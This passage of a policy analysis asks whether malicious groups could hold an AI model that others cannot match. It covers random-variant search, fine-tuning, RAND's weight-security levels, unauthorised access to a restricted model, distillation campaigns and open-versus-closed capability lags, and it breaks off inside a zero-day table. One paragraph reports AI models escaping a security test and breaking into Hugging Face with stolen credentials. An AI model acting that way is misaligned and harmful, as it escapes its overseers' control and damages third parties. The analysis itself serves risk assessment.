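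Selection mattered more for weaker models, though the results could be misleading. On a chemistry task, a search raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score to 24.9%, while simple voting stayed below 7%. However, always naming the most common type of reaction would have scored 31.9%, and the search had mostly found variants that leaned towards that answer. Dufour and colleagues tested language models of up to seven billion weights and don't rule out that larger ones have better models nearby.

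A vote among 50 models also differs from the opening case, which involves a single file. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) searched for one good variant instead. They used a statistical model, fitted to the scores so far, to choose which variant to try next. In most of their comparisons, which used Qwen2.5 models of up to three billion weights, 200 tries chosen this way matched or beat 1,000 random ones. A rival who searches this way may therefore need fewer tries than the group that got lucky.

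Their work also shows that a search can select variants whose high scores are partly due to chance. They ranked 200 variants by their score on the 200 GSM8K problems used for selection, then tested them all on other problems. Up to a selection score of about 80%, variants that scored higher also did better on the other problems. Between 80% and 88%, higher selection scores brought no further improvement. On MATH-500, where few useful variants seemed to exist, the search raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's selection score from 58% to almost 64%, but its average score on new problems fell slightly below the original model's.

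One result from Cendra and colleagues comes close to the opening case. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The original three-billion-weight model solved 15.5% of the test problems, and the best variants from ten searches solved 19.7% on average. One search found a variant that solved 34.5%, while the next-best search reached 21.3%. Purely random search never found anything as good. In later searches, the researchers tried to find the region containing that variant again and failed, even when they searched only the same small part of the space of possible changes.

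A search can find a much better model that the same people can't easily find again. But the advantage was narrow. A vote among 20 variants from the lucky search solved 57.8% of the problems, while a vote among 20 from the next-best search solved 55.7%. A rival without the lucky variant could have beaten it with a vote among 20 ordinary ones, but would have had to run the model 20 times for each question.

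*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation for why lucky variants turn up for some tasks and not others. For each of 18 models, the researchers made 300 random variants, kept the 20 that scored best and tested those on new problems. On GSM8K, 12 of the models had variants that still beat the original. The researchers then repeated the search for nine particular behaviours, such as answering in a given language or replacing words according to a made-up table. Success depended on how precisely the model had to change to produce the behaviour. The search succeeded in 17% of cases in the quarter where the widest range of changes worked, and in none of the cases in the quarter where the range was narrowest. For the three narrowest behaviours, it failed in every model.

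They also found that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities that a model already had. Adding one list of numbers to each layer, the same for every question, raised average accuracy over 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard fine-tuning method with far more adjustable numbers reached 74.5%. If chance variants work the same way, a rival that knew what to train for could often reach the same ability by ordinary training.

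Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, adds that good variants can be common and still hard to pick out. The ranking of search methods for a seven-billion-weight model on Countdown changed from one set of problems to another. Results looked better when variants were selected using the test answers, but a real searcher wouldn't have those.

### Whether others could repeat the search

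These results suggest a dilemma for premise 1. If each try takes few resources, a malicious group can search for a better model, but so can everyone else. Others may be unable to repeat a search that takes many resources, but few malicious groups could have done it either.

Searching for a better model by randomly changing a public one is cheap. As long as the group keeps its seed and σ secret, others have to run their own search. If one variant in 1,000 is good enough, they need 1,000 tries on average. Judging by Gan and Isola's experiment, one chip could do that in several hours with a seven-billion-weight model. A larger model would take more computing, but a company or government could easily pay for it.

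Full training runs are expensive to repeat. If a frontier run costs $200 million and succeeds one time in 20, a success costs $4 billion on average. No small group could afford that, but a state might, and a leading developer might get lucky on its first run.

The dilemma is weaker for fine-tuning. In its experiment with gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars. If one fine-tuning run costs $20,000, $2 million pays for 100 runs. Results can also vary more between fine-tuning runs than between runs that train a model from scratch. With a standard deviation of four points, the best of 100 runs would score about ten points above the average, if the differences are not just noise in the test. A serious criminal group could afford that search. Many software companies could too, but they may see no reason to look for a model that is good at intrusion until someone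 uses one against them.

Success by chance also becomes more likely as more groups try. If 100 groups each make one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, although none of them could have counted on it. A group that succeeds has paid for one run, while each of the others should still expect to need another 20. Cheap runs therefore make it more likely that someone will get a better model by luck, and they also make it easier for others to catch up, though they don't guarantee that anyone will.

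Secret data would be a clearer exception to the dilemma. Suppose a group fine-tunes a model on a private collection of unpublished software flaws. Others could not get the same result by trying more seeds, because they lack the data. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a change from 5% to just over 20% of relevant questions took the smaller models from almost universal failure to consistently valid answers, which shows how much the data can outweigh the seed. However, an advantage gained from secret data comes from the group's private knowledge rather than from chance.

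A secret test could have a similar effect, because random search works only if the searcher can tell good variants from bad ones. When Cendra and colleagues raised the number of selection problems from 200 to 1,000, the best model from their searches improved from 71.0% to 73.5% on GSM8K, and the worst from about 68.2% to 70.6%. An intruder with accurate copies of the victims' networks could run the same search as a defender and choose a better model, because the defender's practice exercises would not show which variant works on the real systems.

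Rare luck at large scale is the hardest exception to assess. Suppose five developers each train one frontier model, and each model has a 5% chance of acquiring some dangerous skill that most such models lack. The chance that at least one acquires it is about 23%. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has published enough repeated runs at that scale to estimate the true chance. A lucky developer might not know it had been lucky, because with only one run at that size, better data or a better method could equally explain an unexpectedly strong model. If large models behave like the small ones, the other developers could get the skill reliably from a somewhat larger model, without repeating the lucky run.

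## How a malicious actor could come to hold a better model

A lucky training run leads to misuse only if the model reaches someone who wants to do harm. That person or group could improve a public model, steal a closed one, use a closed one without permission, or train a new one.

Which of these is realistic depends on who is trying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes malicious actors by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field they want to do harm in, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long they can keep trying. A disgruntled employee of an AI company might be able to copy a frontier model's weights but have no machines to run them on. A criminal gang might have money and machines but nobody inside the company, while an intelligence agency might have all three.

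### Improving a public model

Fine-tuning a downloadable model is the route open to the most people, because the weights are free and nobody has to steal them. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) described how researchers were making fine-tuning cheaper. One method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers instead. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, this cut the number of values to train by a factor of about 10,000 and seemed to work as well as adjusting all the weights. Combining the method with less precise number formats cut the memory needed 15-fold.

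Chan and colleagues argued that cheaper fine-tuning would lead to more attacks. It doesn't change what a violent group hopes to gain from an attack, but if a fine-tuned model can coach the group, the attack becomes easier, and some groups that would have been put off will go ahead. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps governments monitor and deter such groups. Chan and colleagues thought the help to attackers would outweigh this, though they admitted substantial uncertainty.

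Their example was a chemical attack, and they conceded that 2023 models did not seem helpful for one. Developers have since become less confident that models are unhelpful for weapons in general. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

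Some improvements don't change the weights. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and others, who found that giving a model tools, or running it inside a program that organises its work, could make it significantly more capable using far less computing than the original training. A group's secret advantage could therefore be in the software around an ordinary public model.

A legitimate product gives a clearer example of how far further training can improve a public model. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely imitated its own product. The table shows the percentage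 of tasks solved by the original model, by Composer 2 and by GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (Cursor's test) | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot's figure) | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 (Cursor's test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The gain was large on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. Outsiders can't check that result, and Cursor had trained the model for just this kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, the gain almost disappears if Moonshot's figure for its own model is right. But some independent evidence supports the method. Composer 2.5, which Cursor made from the same base with the same recipe, came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to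 *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

During reinforcement learning, Cursor's model improved both its average score and its score when it had several attempts at each problem, which suggests that it became able to solve new problems. Cursor tracked both scores because some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve on some attempts. Cursor also gave versions of a smaller model different amounts of further training on code, then ran identical reinforcement learning on each. The versions that predicted code better after the first stage did better after the second, which suggests that the improvement wasn't luck.

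A malicious group could try something similar with intrusion, since a computer can often check whether an attempted break-in has worked. But Cursor's project took a lot of computing. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a vice-president of Cursor said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had. It ran the reinforcement learning on graphics chips in three regions, with a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of practice environments at once. Few criminal groups could run a project like this, and hardly any could do so without being noticed.

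Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. Particle.news reports that a developer noticed a reference to the base model in data returned by Cursor's service, and a co-founder then acknowledged the omission. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. The model's origin came out because Cursor was selling access to it. A group that used its derivative only in private would give outsiders no such clue. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a possible rule that would make American companies say which Chinese models they use. For the same reason, such a rule could be enforced against Cursor but not against a criminal group.

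Composer 2 therefore shows that a derivative can far outperform its public parent in one field and come close to the best closed models. It still scored below GPT-5.4 on all three tests, so a secret model of the same strength would have been better than the public alternatives but not better than every closed model.

An attacker with less money could do less. A lone actor could fine-tune a small model on one rented chip, or try a random search like Gan and Isola's. A successful criminal group could probably afford the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed in its experiment with hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a report that the makers of one extortion program had earned $5.9 million by 2018. But OpenAI's experiment gave only a small lead over other public models in biology. An attacker would probably need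 the resources of a large company or a state to match Cursor's gain, unless the task were much narrower than general programming.

### Stealing the weights

RAND's report is mainly about theft. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to get at a developer's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. It divides attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop most attacks by that class.

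| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Security level | One measure added at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff computers |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
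| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | Stored weights stay on a completely isolated network |

The classes describe how strong an attack is, so the same state can be OC4 in one operation and OC5 in another. RAND puts employees in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

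RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, later called for a national effort to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, so specialists were still working out what it requires. Developers don't say publicly which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which would fall short even of SL2.

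RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. A leak onto the open internet has much the same effect as a release, so a thief would gain an advantage over others only by keeping the weights private.

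No developer appears to have confirmed such a theft from a frontier company in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most of the advanced hacking groups remain undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks.

The boundaries between the attacker classes may also be shifting, because AI helps weaker attackers, as Nevo warns. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* mentions exposed datasets and credentials but no stolen weights. If models can carry out attacks like this for anyone who has them, a gang that RAND would have put in OC3 in 2024 might now manage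 some of the attacks that RAND assigned only to states.

A thief might take know-how instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some valuable methods can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, but the thief would then have to pay for training. A thief who takes the weights also needs the model's architecture, the design of its network, but RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and says that the structure of the weights may reveal it.

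### Using a closed model without permission

Someone can use a closed model without having the file, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because it was good at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from another company.

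Bloomberg reported that the group had been using the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The company had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

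David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. He also said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had, though that is a guess. The case does show that outsiders with few resources and one well-placed member can use a restricted frontier model. They spent far less than Cursor and probably got a model better at intrusion than any they could have made from a public one.

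In other respects they got less than a thief would have, because Anthropic kept control of the model. They could not change the weights, and Anthropic could cut off their access. They had no lead over the organisations that Anthropic had given access to look for flaws, although they may have had one over everyone else. Unauthorised use is therefore most dangerous when an attacker can do the damage before the developer notices.

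### Training a model from scratch

Training a frontier model takes specialised staff, data and a lot of money. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old, and a malicious actor would now have to beat the better models that have followed them. Lone actors and almost all criminal groups lack the resources to do this.

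Pooling computers over the internet could in principle let a larger collective afford the training. Chan and colleagues describe a training method that took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, even though the network connecting the machines was 100 times slower than a data centre's. They expected that collectives might one day build models powerful enough to need safety testing, but did not claim that these collectives would overtake the leading companies. A secret project would also have to recruit many participants without any of them revealing it.

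A state that could steal a model might not find it worth paying to train one. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A training run as expensive as Gemini Ultra's would cost between a quarter and a half of that, and might still produce a model weaker than the leading ones. A richer state could train its own, and if its developers were already among the leaders, it might not be able to steal anything better.

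### The computing needed to use a model

An attacker who has a model's weights may still be unable to use it on a large scale. Every token the model reads or writes takes computation, so the cost rises with use. In 2024 RAND estimated this cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for a frontier model. At that price, an attacker who wanted 100,000 tokens of advice, about the length of a short book, would pay at most 50 cents. Running 10,000 copies of the model, each producing a million tokens a day, would cost up to $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. The attacker would also have to buy or rent the machines.

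Limited computing protects mainly against harms that depend on volume. Probing thousands of companies for weaknesses or holding millions of fraudulent conversations takes a lot of computing, and a lone actor with a stolen model couldn't do either without renting equipment from firms that might notice. But getting help with one difficult step in making a weapon, or finding one serious flaw in widely used software, might take only a few hours on a small set of machines.

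Different actors would also use the same file differently. A gang could use a stolen frontier model against a few valuable targets, while a state could run many copies for months and fine-tune new versions. Of the groups in RAND's classes, those best able to steal a model are also best able to use it at scale. Employees are the exception, because they may have easy access to the weights but no equipment.

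### Which routes involve an unreproducible discovery

Most of the evidence for premise 2 concerns capable models that were not made by accident. Composer 2 came from a method that Cursor repeated, and the people who got into Mythos Preview used a model that Anthropic could presumably have made again. Meta and Mistral lost control of models they had trained on purpose. None of these cases depends on premise 1 or gave a malicious actor sole possession of a model.

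A small group could make an unreproducible discovery only by improving a public model. It would need luck in a random search or a series of fine-tuning runs. Cendra and colleagues' lucky variant shows on a small scale that this can happen, but nobody has documented a malicious group doing it. A state or company that trains frontier models could also have a lucky run, but anyone who can afford such runs would have a capable model without the luck.

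A malicious actor could steal an unreproducible model from whoever found it. A leading developer would still have its own copy and could use it to prepare defences. The greater risk might be a student or small company that found such a model and protected it no better than any other file. An OC2 attacker could steal it, or persuade someone to reveal the seed and the size of the change. But the attacker would first have to learn that the model existed and was unusually good, and even the finder might not know how good it was if its ability was in a field that nobody had tested.

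## How long a private lead lasts

Others can end a private lead by discovering the capability independently, training a model on the outputs of one that already has it, or getting a leaked or published copy. Premise 3 is that none of this will happen in time. Publication or a leak to the open internet can end a lead in a day, but nobody can predict when either will happen. Independent discovery and training on outputs are easier to study, because they depend on how quickly developers improve their models and learn from each other.

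### Why capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Chips had come to do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer calculations. The paper combines the two in one formula:

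p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts those calculations into performance, p. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a.

Pilz and colleagues identify two consequences. Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it (the access effect). The same amount of money also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

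According to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the calculations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together these trends would cut costs by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $28 million in a year, $8 million in two years and $2 million in three. A group with $8 million could have it in two years, but by then a company that still spends $100 million would have something better. The rates for language models may differ.

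Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to reach most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and to stay ahead while older capabilities spread. Smaller developers close the gap if performance approaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits, where further improvement is worth little. The gap widens if the leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else or keep their methods secret. Frontier companies have become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, independent invention and employees who change jobs.

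A group that found one good model by luck gains little from the performance effect, because it can't reliably make a better one. Meanwhile, because of the access effect, the number of rivals that can afford to match its model grows every month.

### How far public models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months behind the frontier since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

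For the newer estimate, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available on each day and looked for the latest date on which the overall leader was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests.

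A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it can break into computer systems, so AISI measured cyber skills separately. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could do to others that require deep expertise. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

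AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. The attack had 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI thought it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do better with them.

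Other estimates for cyber skills are similar. The firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

These figures describe the past. A four-month lag means that today's best public model matches a closed model from four months ago, but public models may take more or less than four months to match today's best closed model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's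 class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

Some leads last much longer than the average. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a test called WeirdML, found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4.

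Neither Epoch nor AISI can observe secret models. Epoch scores only models with enough public test results, and AISI can test only models it can access. Both count time from a model's release, so if a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access, neither method will record those months. Their published figures would be the same even if a criminal group had secretly held the world's best intrusion model since 2024.

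### One pair of models: o1 and R1

The length of the lead depends on what counts as catching up, even for two well-known models. OpenAI's o1 models were among the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, the full version on 17 December. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

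OpenAI's lead over the public was four months measured from the o1 preview, or about one month measured from the full version. However, the WeirdML analysis found that R1 did not really catch up. DeepSeek released an improved R1 on 28 May 2025, which scores 142.2 on Epoch's index, against 142.7 for the full o1. The two scores come from different editions of the index, but they are close enough to suggest a lead of about five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, so a practical test might give a longer lead.

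OpenAI's lead over other top developers was also short. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the full o1 on Epoch's index at the end of March 2025, about three and a half months after o1's release. OpenAI regained first place with o3 just over two weeks later. The lead in cyber skills was even shorter in April 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their large jumps that month.

Once OpenAI had shown o1 to the public, all of these developers knew that such a model was possible and could test it. When a developer keeps a model secret, its rivals don't have this help. They may still reach the same capability while pursuing their own plans, but they have no particular reason to hurry.

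### Distillation

The decline in the computing needed to train a model doesn't fully explain how quickly public models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored nearly as well, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, about an eleventh as many. If the calculations required halved only every nine months, an elevenfold reduction would have taken more than two and a half years. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and algorithms for language models may have improved faster than those for images. Even so, the comparison suggests Moonshot had some other advantage. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with much less computing can compete through talent and distillation.

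Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. In the simplest version, a developer sends many questions to the stronger model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those too. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The resulting model has different weights from the stronger one and may still be weak in areas the questions didn't cover.

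Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of distillation by competitors. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this by using resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

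Some of the requests fit the methods just described. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, rivals can start to narrow a lead within a day of a model's release, even when the developer tries to keep them out.

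The accused companies had not responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Anthropic also competes with them, and in the same post it uses the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. The law and policy site Just Security describes the campaigns as extraction attacks and concludes that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency gains.

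Whether this amounts to theft is disputed, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which leading companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It objects that competitors used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on access from China. However, the companies took no weights, and Anthropic still has its model. Someone could reasonably condemn the false accounts and still regard training on another model's answers as ordinary competition. The dispute affects which sanctions governments can justify, but not how long a lead lasts.

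It is also unclear how much the exchanges helped. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 750 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. But a small amount of well-chosen material can teach a model a specific skill, so the total is a poor measure of the exchanges' value.

Distillation is one of the fastest ways to catch up, but rivals cannot distil a hidden model because they never see its outputs. Investigators might recover some of its work after an attack, such as a program it wrote to exploit a flaw. This could reveal that the capability exists, but a few programs are little training data compared with even the smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic described. Meanwhile, the holder of the hidden model can still distil from everyone else's models and add what it learns to its own.

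### A worked example

The measured lags can still give a rough estimate of how long a secret model would stay ahead if other developers are moving towards the same capability. Suppose that on 1 January a group has a secret model three months ahead of the best closed model, and that public models trail closed ones by four months. Other developers match the secret model on 1 April, and the public can download an equivalent on 1 August, seven months after the group had it.

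A secret model that only matches the best closed model gives no lead over developers and a four-month lead over the public. The table also includes a model that falls between the best closed and best public models, and shows the leads if the public lag is six months, the figure from Epoch's stricter rule.

| Secret model compared with the best closed model | Lead over other developers | Lead over the public (four-month lag) | Lead over the public (six-month lag) |
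|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Equal | None | 4 months | 6 months |
| Two months behind | None | 2 months | 4 months |

The best closed model may be secret. If a company has an unreleased model two months ahead of the one it sells, a group that appears to be three months ahead of the company is only one month ahead.

Members of the public also have very different equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months overall, but the configuration it lists for the open-weight model Kimi K3 has at least 64 specialised chips. On a general index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the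 best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. For a small company that has to run a model on its own equipment, the secret model's lead would last longer than the table suggests.

### When the estimate fails

The example treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be ahead in one skill and behind in another. The security firm Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets users see data they shouldn't. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, while the best result from Anthropic's programming tool was 37%, SC Media reports. Yet Semgrep's technical chief said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels when the British and American institutes tested it on building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder.

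Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos explains that an intruder has to find a flaw and then exploit it. A secret model that is a year ahead only at exploiting flaws could be enough for an attack, because the group could use a public model to find them. General progress might take a long time to produce such a narrow skill, and the skill might not require a large budget. Pilz and colleagues note that DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Their expectation that the biggest spenders will reach new capabilities first is therefore weaker for specialised models.

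Secret data, such as a private collection of software flaws, can also prolong a lead. Rivals would have to find the same flaws or gather equally useful material, and the lags in the example can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

When progress is faster, rivals close a given gap in capability sooner, but each month of lead also amounts to a larger gap. Lyptus measured how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A secret model that could handle tasks twice as long as its best rival's would have a lead of almost ten months at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. A model three months ahead could handle tasks about 24% longer than its rival's at the slower rate and 44% longer at the faster one.

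The gap between closed and public models may not stay constant. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If these rates continued, public models would catch up, and the lead over the public would shrink towards the lead over other developers. Another jump like the one in April 2026 would widen the gap, at least for a while.

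A rival with more computing power may not need to wait for a better model. When Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate of progress, models would take about ten months to improve that much. The holder of a secret model could also spend more on each task, but a small group would run out of money long before a large company or a government did.

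## Whether a private lead helps attackers more than defenders

A lead of a few months is dangerous only if its holder can do serious harm in that time to people who don't have the model. Premise 4 is that sole possession helps attack more than defence. This needs an argument even when the holder is malicious, because defenders who lack the model have other tools, and in some fields these may be enough.

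The term "offence–defence balance" comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favours the defender. Critics object that the balance has no agreed definition and cannot be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann answer both objections for conventional war, but measurement is harder for AI misuse because outsiders know few of the costs on either side.

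An attacker can benefit from being the only one with a technology, or from a technology that makes attack easier than defence even when everyone has it. Premise 4 is about the first advantage, while the ratio describes the second. For example, a thief with the only tool that can find a certain kind of software flaw has a large advantage, but if the companies that write the software get the tool too, they can repair many of the flaws first. A recipe for a cheap poison with no antidote, by contrast, stays dangerous however many people have it.

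### How the balance changes as both sides improve

A technology can favour attackers at one level of strength and defenders at another. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this with a simple formula for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender search hard enough to find A and D of them, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

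E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. A better search tool has the same effect as more effort, so a better AI model raises A for the attacker or D for the defender. The table applies the formula to an invented system with 100 flaws.

| Who has the AI model | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Zero-days |
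|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 10 | 9 |
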